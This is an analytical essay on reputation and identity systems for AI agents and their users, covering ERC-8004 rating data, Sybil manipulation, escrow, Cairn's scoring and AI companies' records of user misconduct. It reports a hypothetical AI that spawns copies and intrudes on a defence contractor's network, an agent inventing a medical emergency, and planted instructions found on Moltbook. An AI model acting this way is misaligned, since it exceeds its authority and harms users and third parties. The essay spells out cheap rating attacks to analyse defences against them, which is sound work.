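Permanent identifiers for agents would make it harder to pass off one agent as another. Under the scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, each agent has a private cryptographic key, so somebody who copies its model doesn't get its identity. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that identifiers must withstand: altering one in transit, forging one, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures help with all three. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish even identical copies and link each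 one to the people or companies behind it.

Such links reduce privacy. A hotel that recognises a customer's agent could learn where he travels and what he can afford, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding sensitive details from most recipients, for example by showing a user's identity only to public authorities, but they concede that any recipient may pass the details on. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says it is too early to know whether identity schemes for agents will work at scale.

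An identifier also doesn't prove that its owner has only one. Gatta and colleagues note that ERC-8004 gives an agent a persistent identity on the blockchain but doesn't tie it to a verified person or company. The owner can abandon an identity with a bad rating and register another.

### Scores held by the operator

Whitewashing becomes much harder if the score belongs to a verified operator. The travel company can replace its agent overnight, but it can't as easily replace its registration, bank account and customers. A new agent would start with the company's record, so an honest operator wouldn't be treated as an unproven newcomer each time it launched one. The score would also apply to the party that makes money from the agent.

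In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link from an AI's actions to a responsible human "thin identity". They compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers. Companies can hide behind subsidiaries, but starting another copy of a model is far easier than setting up another company.

Attaching ratings to verified operators makes it harder for new ones to enter the market, especially a student or volunteer who has built a good agent, because they must pass verification and start with a blank record. An operator's average can also hide a bad agent. If a company has 19 agents rated 4.8 and one rated 3.8, with equal numbers of ratings, its average is 4.75. Customers need to see both the agent's score, to judge its work, and the operator's score, to judge whoever is responsible for fixing mistakes.

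Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans responsible will not be enough, because people can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. They want the law to treat certain groups of AIs as "A-corps", companies that AIs run and humans own. Each company would hold property and sign its actions with a digital certificate. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that the owners would have to disclose who they are and that the company's assets could be legally seized. The AIs running the company would need those assets, for example to pay for computing power, so they would try to avoid penalties. An agent would then have something of its own to lose, as a driver does. This incentive depends on AIs pursuing stable goals over long periods, but the requirement to name human owners is useful even if they don't.

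### Stakes and honest effort

A stake can deter cheating by an operator whose future business is worth little, but it also burdens honest operators. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a larger stake never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it. Locking up money makes extra business less profitable, so the operator has less reason to attract it with good work. An operator might cut effort by using a cheaper model or checking fewer answers. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting the stake no higher than needed to prevent cheating.

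Stakes and fees can also keep out honest people who are short of money. Friedman and Resnick show that an entry fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. A stake that grows with the volume of business is less of a burden on small operators. In the travel example, an operator with less than $28,600 in monthly bookings would need no stake at all. But this exemption depends on the $10,000 it costs to start again. If new identities were free, every operator, including newcomers, would have to stake about 36% of its volume. Verifying operators and requiring stakes therefore work well together, because an identity that is hard to replace allows a smaller stake.

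Someone must also decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to bonds partly because a bond needs a central authority to rule on misconduct. Bad tax advice is much harder to prove than a missing deposit, and an operator that could lose $25,000 over a disputed answer might avoid difficult questions.

### Users with new accounts or agents of their own

Users can whitewash too. Ford and Strauss, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out that a banned user can open another account. If an agent reports a user for attempted fraud, that user may need only a new email address to carry on. The operator could ask for a phone number, a payment card or a passport, but it would hold more of its users' personal data and exclude people who lack these things. It could instead limit what its agents do for new users in their first month, but that would also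 restrict honest newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to hold people to one name without revealing who they are. A trusted intermediary would give each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a particular setting, such as a group of related forums. In their analogy for the cryptography, the user writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She can then prove that her pseudonym is valid, but the intermediary doesn't know what it is. Ford and Strauss would instead hold "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receive one pseudonym.

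Neither scheme would stop a user from borrowing a friend's pseudonym. A lasting name also keeps old misconduct on record, but the punishment can end sooner than the record does. In Friedman and Resnick's game with permanent names, punishing a player for one round was enough to keep players honest.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the user sends an agent in his place. Manic (2026) observes in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* that an agent may do things on a customer's behalf that the customer would not do himself. Suppose a user asks his personal agent to get a refund from a travel company, and overnight it sends 400 messages and invents a medical emergency. If only the agent receives the bad rating, a user who told it to lie can switch to another agent. If only the user receives it, he may lose access over something he never requested.

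Arbel and colleagues imagine a worse case. A man's AI offers to speed up his home internet, and he taps "Yes" but does nothing else. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because one of the agents had used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection.

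In both cases, a fair rating depends on what the user asked for. If he told his agent to invent the emergency, the report belongs on his record, but if he only asked for a refund, it belongs on the record of the agent's operator. The travel company can't see his instructions, and the operator, which can, has a reason to blame him. An outside reviewer could settle the dispute only by reading the user's private conversation with his agent.

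## Ratings of AI agents in practice

People and programs have been able to rate AI agents on a public ledger since 29 January 2026, when the ERC-8004 standard went live on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep so that no single company can rewrite it. Anyone can register an agent there or rate one without permission, so the standard has become a large test of agent ratings without a platform like Uber or eBay to decide which ratings count.

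### Three registries

ERC-8004 consists of three registries, each a program on the blockchain that anyone can use. The Identity Registry gives an agent a number and can point to a registration file that names the agent, describes it and lists the services it offers.

The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients, the parties that hire agents. A client submits a number and up to two labels for what it measures, such as "uptime", and may link to a document with details of the task. Clients can withdraw their feedback, which marks the record but doesn't delete it. Anyone can reply to the feedback.

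The Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as having another party rerun the same job. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the registry as not yet meaningfully populated. The paper also found that no reviewer had withdrawn a rating.

Ratings go only from clients to agents. A client that is also a registered agent can have a score, but only for the work it sells. Human users have no score. In the first draft, which Ethereum published in August 2025, an agent had to authorise a client's feedback when accepting the task. This linked each rating to a task, but it also let agents choose their reviewers. The live version has no such rule, so any wallet (a blockchain account that anyone can create) can rate any agent, unless the wallet belongs to the agent's owner or an authorised operator.

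A rating may therefore have little to do with work done for a customer. In May, a reviewer on Base, another blockchain that hosts the registries, gave an agent 89 for "accuracy". According to QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), the reviewer had read the agent's registration and card and confirmed that the agent responded.

### 155,000 ratings

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to 13 May 2026. There were 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

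| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback without them | 16% | 78% | 87% |

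Most registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no registration file. Across the registry, 49,187 agents shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain. A placeholder can be legitimate, because some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out. An account linked to the platform Nookplot, for example, passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities. Even among rated agents on Base, about 41% had no registration file when the study ended, so a client could not have learned from the registry how to hire them.

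To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. When several reviewers had the same original funder, they flagged the group as a suspected campaign. A common funder doesn't prove fraud, since somebody might pay for several colleagues' wallets, but some groups' behaviour is harder to explain that way. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback there. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents. Seventy-nine of these wallets had no further activity.

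Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the programs may just have been filling the registry. On Ethereum, the choice of targets looks more deliberate. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, compared with 26% of rated agents overall.

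Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two blockchains were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a stranger can rely on it, and the Reputation Registry met none of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A small group must not be able to move the score at will. Each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it earns.

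The scales differ because the standard lets reviewers record almost anything as a number, including response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures. Ratings with the same label can also use different scales. Those labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent rated 5 out of 5 by one client and 95 out of 100 by another would average 50, even though both clients were delighted.

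The score is also easy to move, because the registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, an attacker can change its average to any target *τ* with one more rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. To bring its average to zero, an attacker would submit a single rating of (1,553 × 0) − (1,552 × 99.9), or about −155,000. Uber passengers can't do this because the lowest rating they can give is one star.

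Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but a slower attack using many zeros would still be cheap. One zero would lower the same agent's average only to 99.8, but 171 zeros would bring it below 90 and cost 46 cents in total, at the median cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base. The attacker might not need many wallets, since one reviewer on Base had rated a single agent 1,181 times. If the registry used the median instead of the average, bringing the score to zero would take more zeros than the agent had honest ratings and would cost about $4.20.

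Almost no feedback came with evidence of an interaction. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of records had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers might have hired the agent without recording it, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone through x402, a standard for payments by software. At most 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This check would miss clients who paid in another way or used a free service, but they are unlikely to make up most of the other reviewers.

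Finally, manipulation cost very little. One rating was enough to move the median agent's score across 90, at a cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a rating. That is still a small amount to steal. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money, so their results do not show how much harm fake ratings do.

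### The designers' defence

The standard's designers did not intend anyone to trust the raw average. As Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, the specification includes a warning that averaging everyone's feedback invites Sybil attacks, and the function that calculates an average requires the caller to list the reviewers to include. The caller can also limit the average to feedback with a single label. The designers expect other services to do more complex scoring and to rate the reviewers.

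Xiong and colleagues reply that nobody has yet built the system for rating reviewers, that the labels have no agreed meanings, and that any outside service has to start from the same unreliable feedback. The company Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base, but only Helixa's users benefit.

The designers' defence works for a buyer who already knows which reviewers to trust. A travel company could choose to trust ten business partners and ignore everyone else's ratings, and the rating of −155,000 would then have no effect. But most agents would have no ratings from those partners, and the company would be relying on people it already knew, which it could have done without a registry.

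For the next version, Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each label a fixed unit and range, limiting each reviewer's influence, and counting reviewers whose wallets share a funder as one reviewer. The last measure would make Sybil attacks harder but would not end them, because a careful cheat could fund each wallet from a different source.

### Counts since May

Registrations have multiplied since the study, but by how much is unclear. ASPERN, a company that sells data on AI agents, reported 941,317 in its *Overview* on 21 October and 2.36 million in *Where anyone was rated* on 3 December. It changed its description of the figure between the two dates, so some of the increase may come from a new way of counting. Its all-time total for payments between agents fell from $1.0 million in October to $170,215 on its page of 1 December, which only a correction could explain.

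The quality of the ratings does not appear to have improved. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings that ASPERN had read by 3 December, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater. When ASPERN contacted 2,520 servers that supposedly hosted agents, 369 responded successfully.

TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* found 374,082 feedback records on the Base blockchain. Three quarters of them were about a single agent and came from 62 addresses, around 4,500 ratings per address. Sentinel8004's *ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet* found 1,797 wallets on another blockchain, Celo, that had raised the scores of three agents. Each wallet had made two transactions, one to receive money and one to give a rating. Both organisations produce their own scores and so have a reason to criticise the raw ratings, but their findings resemble those of Xiong and colleagues.

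OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that more active agents on Ethereum had better reputations, after statistical adjustment. The scores may therefore partly reflect real use, although owners who keep their agents busy may also be more likely to buy ratings for them.

### Ratings that require a payment

Uber lets only the passenger who took a trip rate it. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar rule for agents, requiring every rating to refer to a completed payment or a confirmed task.

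ERC-8004 already lets reviewers include proof of payment, but the registry doesn't verify it, so someone else has to. On Base, reviewers claimed to include such proof in 770 records. Flagged reviewers had written 93% of these, the same share as among records with no evidence.

If only paying customers could rate an agent, people who never hired it would be kept out, and anyone who wanted to give it an unfairly low rating would have to pay for at least one job. The rule would do much less to stop owners from rating their own agents. An owner can send his agent a dollar from a second wallet, give it a perfect rating and keep the dollar, so the rating costs him only the transaction fee. Faking ratings would cost more if someone took a cut of each payment. If a marketplace kept 5% and weighted ratings by the amount paid, an owner would have to give up $500 to fake ratings for $10,000 worth of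 jobs.

### Escrow

With escrow, the client deposits the payment with a neutral party, which releases it once the agent has done the work. The outcome can serve as a rating. In the discussion of ERC-8004 on Ethereum's forum, a developer gives the example of Alice, who doubts that Bob will do a job properly, and Bob, who doubts that she will pay. They agree in advance what will release her deposit. A group of voters might approve the result, a third party might run the job again, or Bob might prove that he ran it on secure hardware. The escrow could also pay him automatically after a set time unless Alice objects. Another developer on the forum describes a system for resolving disputes that would write its verdict directly into the Reputation and Validation Registries.

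Such a record depends less on anyone's opinion. If a fixed test decides whether the money goes to Bob or back to Alice, her sympathy for him can't inflate his record, and he can't punish her for a harsh verdict. Escrow also protects him from nonpayment, one of the main risks a seller would check a client's rating for.

However, the record is only as reliable as the test. A test can miss a security hole, and if another copy of the same model checks the work, it may repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. If the escrow pays Bob unless Alice objects, and Alice can't tell that his advice was wrong, she will let the payment go through and her silence will count as approval.

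Escrow is already in use, but its outcomes are hard to connect to ERC-8004 scores. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace system on Base, the client's money goes into a shared account, and an evaluator may check the work before the agent receives the payment, minus fees. Xiong and colleagues found 669 ratings with a traceable payment code, and 668 of these payments went into that account. But the deposits did not identify the job, and none of the addresses that the escrow paid matched a payment address in an ERC-8004 registration. Somebody would have to link the two sets of addresses before a refund could count against an agent's score.

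### A limit on what false ratings can cost

A payment system can limit how much money false ratings put at risk instead of trying to identify them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a network in which each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed amount. A buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of these links connects them and has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback frees it for later payments, and negative feedback removes it permanently.

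Suppose honest agents have two links, each worth $10, to a dishonest agent. The dishonest agent can create four Sybil identities and declare $1,000 of trust between them, but every payment from an honest buyer must still pass through those two links, so the honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk at any time. In tests of a prototype with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit.

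A malicious buyer could attack honest sellers by paying them and then giving negative feedback to use up the trust placed in them. Zhang and colleagues also limit this attack, because the buyer can gain trust only by first paying honest sellers and giving them positive feedback, and attacking uses it up. If chains of trust can have at most four links, an attacker who spends $100 with honest sellers can destroy at most $300 of trust between honest agents.

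The network has to start from agents that somebody has declared trustworthy, and a new seller pays one of them to join. This payment is much like the dues imposed on newcomers in systems where people can easily create new pseudonyms. A typical payment would cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to process, which is expensive in a market where the median paid agent on Base had earned $0.70.

### Separate records for different work

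A verified rating can still mislead a buyer if it concerns the wrong kind of work. *AgentReputation* would give an agent a separate "card" for each kind of task, recording how well it did and how strictly its results were checked. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and 10 security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate, and 30 expert-reviewed security audits with an 85% success rate.

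α has the higher overall success rate, at about 92% to β's 87%, but β has the stronger security cards, because an expert's review is better evidence than a scanner's. The client could reject α or ask it for a larger stake.

Splitting the record leaves less evidence in each part, though. With 30 audits, β's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. *AgentReputation* is also only a design so far. It ranks kinds of checking but lists as an open problem how much more an expert's review should count than an automated test. Agents could collude with the people who check them, so it suggests assigning checkers at random.

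### Cairn's fading scores

Cairn, the service in which agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards, is already running. Each rating is a number from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with written descriptions of the levels. The rater can add a reason, a list of failures and measurements such as cost. A rating normally has full weight if the rater used the tool and half weight if the rater only inspected it. For the coding agent Claude Code, a small model can write ratings automatically after the agent uses a tool, which would avoid the problem of missing ratings that distorted eBay's scores.

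Cairn's score combines the ratings with a measure of how much evidence there is. It keeps two totals, *α* for good evidence and *β* for bad, which both start at 1. A rating *s* with weight *w* adds *ws* to *α* and *w*(1 − *s*) to *β*. Whatever each total has gained above 1 halves every three days. The average *μ*, the amount of evidence *n* and the confidence *c* are

*μ* = *α*/(*α* + *β*), *n* = *α* + *β* − 2, *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3),

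and the score is *cμ* + (1 − *c*)/2. With little evidence, the score therefore stays close to 0.5. Suppose a new agent gets four perfect ratings in one day, then none for three days, and then a zero:

| | *α* | *β* | *μ* | *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four perfect ratings | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Three days later | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
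| One rating of zero | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The zero lowers the score by only 0.05. It would lower the score of an agent with no other ratings from 0.50 to 0.46. Cairn also reports the confidence, so a buyer can tell an unrated agent from a mediocre one.

Forgetting old ratings helps when an agent gets a new model, but a half-life of three days is very short. An agent that received one perfect rating every day would never score above about 0.72. The rating for a disaster would keep only 1% of its weight after 20 days, so an agent that had deleted a customer's records could recover by staying inactive for three weeks, without even changing its name.

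### Simulated attacks on Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* tests this method on simulated agents, some of which give wrong answers or dishonest ratings. When agents rated truthfully, the final scores differed from the faulty agents' actual accuracy by only 0.017 on average. The method also caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then began to give wrong answers.

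In Cairn, groups of dishonest raters caused little damage while they were a minority, but once close to half of the agents gave all their peers a zero, the system began to misclassify nearly every honest agent. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ERC-8004 feedback, far above the share at which Cairn's method fails. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, but according to the paper, Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. The evidence in a rating is also the rater's own account of what happened.

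A strict minimum score unexpectedly made it harder to detect agents that always gave wrong answers. The researchers measured detection on a scale where 1 means catching all such agents without accusing any others. Detection was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they merely favoured those with high scores, but it fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below 0.5. Nobody used the suspected agents, so there were no new ratings to confirm the suspicion, and the old ones faded. Uber avoids this problem by removing the driver and keeping the record. An operator that used fading scores would have to store records of proven misconduct separately, or keep testing suspects on harmless tasks.

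Warnings were also hard to find. In a search test on Cairn's actual records, an agent described its task, and the system looked for the tool or data source that an agent had used for it. The right one appeared among the first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time when its ratings were mostly negative, because reports of failure tend to use different words from descriptions of tasks. An agent searching for a tool might therefore see no warning about a bad one.

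### Agents as raters

The largest test of Cairn's ratings took place on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. About 73% of these agents averaged more than 0.65, and a tenth averaged less than 0.35. The weak comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting, but the model also found 18 attempts to plant instructions for other agents.

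These ratings had almost no correlation with agents' upvotes on Moltbook (0.03) or with their karma, the site's measure of standing (0.02). The lowest-rated agents had a median karma of 117, and the highest-rated had 116. This suggests that votes on an agents' network measure popularity, much as they do among people. A second model's ratings broadly matched the first's, with a correlation of 0.85, but two models can have the same biases, and the study had no independent measure of which agents were trustworthy. Judging comments is also easier than judging whether an agent did a job properly.

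Ratings in both directions remain rare. AgentValve accepts feedback from both the payer and the payee, but it is a prototype. The Agent Rating Protocol, in which two agents rate each other and both ratings are revealed at the same time, is available as a software package. According to ClawKit, it also flags raters who give everyone five stars, changes some of its measures so that agents can't aim for them, and bases voting power on how long an agent has operated rather than on its scores. A rater who inflates scores could avoid being flagged by giving an occasional four, and an honest rater with consistently good partners might be flagged by mistake. ClawKit gives no figures for how many agents use the protocol, and its claims about preventing manipulation come from the developer.

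### Complaints from a traceable wallet

These designs address some problems of human platforms better than others. Scoring on a fixed test doesn't become more lenient over the years, as ratings by Uber passengers or employers might, and it doesn't depend on an agent's name or a client's accent. Payment checks keep out ratings from people who never paid for the service, and separate records make comparisons fairer. But none of the designs lets buyers judge advice they don't understand, and payment checks also exclude third parties who were harmed but paid nothing.

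Retaliation may even become easier, because an ERC-8004 rating permanently shows which wallet gave it. An agent can look up who complained and refuse that client's next job or charge more for it. eBay's anonymous ratings prevented this. A client could protect himself by complaining from a new wallet, but his rating would then look just like one from a Sybil identity. A trusted intermediary could confirm that he had paid without revealing which client he was, but this would bring back the kind of middleman that ERC-8004 was meant to make unnecessary.

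These records mostly leave out the client's conduct. Escrow ensures that clients pay, but a client who asks one agent after another to write fraudulent invoices, and pays promptly each time, still has a flawless payment history.

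## When the AI rates the user

A client who has AI agents write fraudulent invoices and pays promptly has a flawless record only because nobody asks the agents what he wanted from them. If agents could rate their clients, the next agent he hired might be more careful with him. Uber drivers already rate passengers, and studies of rated customers give some idea of how he would react to being rated.

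### Customers with low ratings

Platforms let workers rate customers partly because bad customers are expensive, according to Darden School of Business' *Keeping Score*. Some abuse staff, damage property or invent complaints. Ratings help a platform identify customers it would rather not serve and may encourage the rest to behave. They also help keep drivers and hosts content, which matters because the platform would have nothing to sell without those workers.

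The fourth premise implies that a low rating should make a customer behave better. *Feedback as a two-way street* (Kim, Anik and Cian, 2021) found the opposite. In the first of its three studies, people who received a low rating were more likely to misbehave towards service providers than people who received a high one or who only knew that someone was rating them. Inexperience with such ratings didn't explain the difference. In the second study, participants who played customers could punish the provider who had scored them, for instance by assigning an unpleasant task. Those with a low score were 82% more likely to punish the provider. Low scores provoked customers more than they provoked service providers. The third study surveyed Uber customers.

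The 82% is a relative increase, so if ten in 100 customers would have punished the provider anyway, about 18 would do so after a low score. Participants could also retaliate against the person who had scored them, whereas an Uber passenger's next driver is usually a stranger. But the difference between customers and providers is plausible outside the laboratory too, because workers expect to be assessed, while customers who have paid expect to do the assessing.

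Rated customers may also blame the platform. In an experiment described by the New York Institute of Technology, students dealt with lenders through a book-lending platform and then received a review saying the lender would or would not lend to them again. Students who got the bad review rated the platform poorly. In other versions of the experiment, consumers who could reply to a review were less likely to criticise the platform. Brooklyn College, where one of the researchers works, calls the study the first empirical one on the subject.

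Knowing about the rating did no comparable harm in the first study by Kim and colleagues, so an operator might tell users that their conduct counts but not show them a low score. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, shows scores only to its highest-rated customers. However, users who can't see their scores can't correct them. According to the Darden School of Business, workers who expect hostility may give everyone a good rating. An AI agent has less reason to do this because it has no shift to get through.

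Ratings can also reduce misconduct by letting providers turn customers away, even if no customer behaves better. *Peer-to-Peer Markets with Bilateral Ratings* (Ke, Sun and Jiang, 2024) models a market in which each provider sets a price, each customer applies to one provider, and each provider can serve one customer. When customers and providers rate each other, a provider with several applicants takes the one who costs least to serve. Prices may then be higher than if only customers gave ratings, because providers end up competing for different groups of customers.

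An AI operator can serve almost everyone at once, so it rarely has to choose between customers. It gains from refusing a customer mainly when serving them costs more than they pay. But that customer may be confused or have a lot of work to do, and neither is misconduct. An operator that wants to oversee users should therefore exclude the cost of serving them from any conduct score.

### What AI companies already record

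Anthropic and OpenAI both keep records of suspected misconduct by users and act on them, though neither publishes star ratings of its users. They use AI models for much of the judging. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of violation. If a classifier detects an attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply with added instructions or stop it.

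Some measures affect a single conversation, and others follow the user.

| Measure | Does it outlast the conversation? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude ends an abusive chat | No | The user opens a new one |
| Stricter filters on Claude | Yes | Anthropic removes them after a period with few or no violations |
| Extra checks on GPT-5.6 | Yes, across ChatGPT and Codex | They expire unless new flags extend them |
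| Suspended access to OpenAI's cyber-capable models through its API | Yes, for one user or a whole organisation | After seven days, or sooner through support |
| OpenAI's block on an operator's customer | Yes | OpenAI cannot currently lift it |
| Account ban | Yes | A successful appeal |
| Prediction that a user is under 18 | Yes | An age check |
| Verified access for security work | Yes, for the approved account | The company can withdraw it |

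The extra checks come closest to a rating. If an account makes many requests about cybersecurity or biology that OpenAI's automated systems consider risky, every request it sends to the stronger versions of GPT-5.6 may go through an additional check, even the harmless ones. Risky requests in Codex, the company's coding agent, can also slow down the same user's responses in ChatGPT. The user can switch to a faster but less capable model that doesn't have these checks. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a similar practice of temporarily applying more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break the rules.

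OpenAI had meant to rely less on a user's history. In early 2026, when it diverted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model, it wrote in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on requests "in most cases". The later rules for GPT-5.6 use both kinds of check. History can also affect the penalty. In a 2024 report to European regulators, OpenAI listed a user's "track record" among the factors it considers when deciding on one.

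OpenAI can act against people who have never opened an account with it. It asks operators to attach a stable code, such as a scrambled email address, to each customer's requests. If one customer's requests look suspicious, the code lets OpenAI suspend that customer alone, after warnings and a review by a person. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the operator's whole organisation can lose access if the requests carry no code.

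Age prediction assesses who the user is, and an adult mistaken for a minor loses more access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the topics a user raises, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. Adults whom the system takes for teenagers keep their accounts with some content restricted, and can remove the restrictions with a selfie or an identity document. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that Claude is for adults only, so the company disables a flagged account until its owner passes an age check. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic announced the age flags in December and checks of government identity documents the following April.

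Verified access works more like a good rating, because it lets a user do more. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, updated in October 2026, has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on a client's or an employer's own systems, is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Applicants prove who they are and what they do, so newcomers can qualify without months of good conduct with Claude. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Approval doesn't extend to an applicant's other organisations, and Anthropic can withdraw it at its sole discretion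 if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### When Claude leaves

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The models may do this as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive user have failed, or when the user asks them to. Anthropic tells them not to end a chat if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

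When Claude ends a chat, the user can't send further messages in it, but he can still open another, and his other chats are unaffected. He can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. The ended chat does not by itself count against him anywhere else, whereas a driver who orders a drunk passenger out of the car can also give him one star. ChatGPT also ends some conversations over concerns about violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the user's account.

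### Reasons for keeping a record

The best reason to keep a record is that some misuse is visible only across conversations. A fraudster might ask for a polite payment reminder on Monday, a bank's letterhead on Tuesday and advice on talking to elderly customers on Wednesday, each an ordinary request by itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence and says that trained staff review flagged accounts in context, including patterns over time. If OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

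Many honest users have a history of requests that looks like a dangerous user's. A crime novelist asks about poisons for months, and a security tester asks how to break into computers because that is his job. A longer record makes them look worse, because it contains more of these requests.

A company that has a record of a user's behavior must still decide what to do with it. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence, but did not tell the police. The following February, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Victims, families and the provincial government have sued. OpenAI says the conversations justified a suspension but did not meet its higher threshold for contacting the police. No court has yet decided whether a report would have prevented the killings. In a column on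 the lawsuits for the Korean news site iNews24, the lawyer Jung (2026) points out that a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that never looked. That possibility gives operators a motive to keep fewer records or to report more people.

Operators also need some basis for deciding whom to check more closely. Otherwise, they must either make every user prove his identity or let everyone use the most dangerous abilities. With a record of each user, an operator can ask only a few people for documents. However, checking the request usually intrudes less. An operator should scrutinize a request to break into a hospital's network whoever sends it, but has no reason to scrutinize a request for a soup recipe, even from someone with ten flags. A record adds most when the request alone reveals little, as in the fraudster's case, so the operator could consult it only for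 requests in the same field as the earlier flags.

Some people also want to protect the AI. Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly as part of its research on model welfare, the possibility that an AI's own interests matter morally. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users kept seeking harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and it chose the measure partly because it has little downside.

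Training could produce all of this behaviour without Claude experiencing anything, so the tests can't show that abuse hurts Claude. A precaution with few drawbacks can still be reasonable. But that argument supports letting the model leave, which ends any suffering there may be, much more strongly than it supports giving the user a lasting low score. Such a score would certainly harm a person, while the harm to the AI may not exist. It would help the AI only if it deterred abuse, and in the studies of rated customers, low scores made people behave worse.

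### Nine malicious users in 100 flagged

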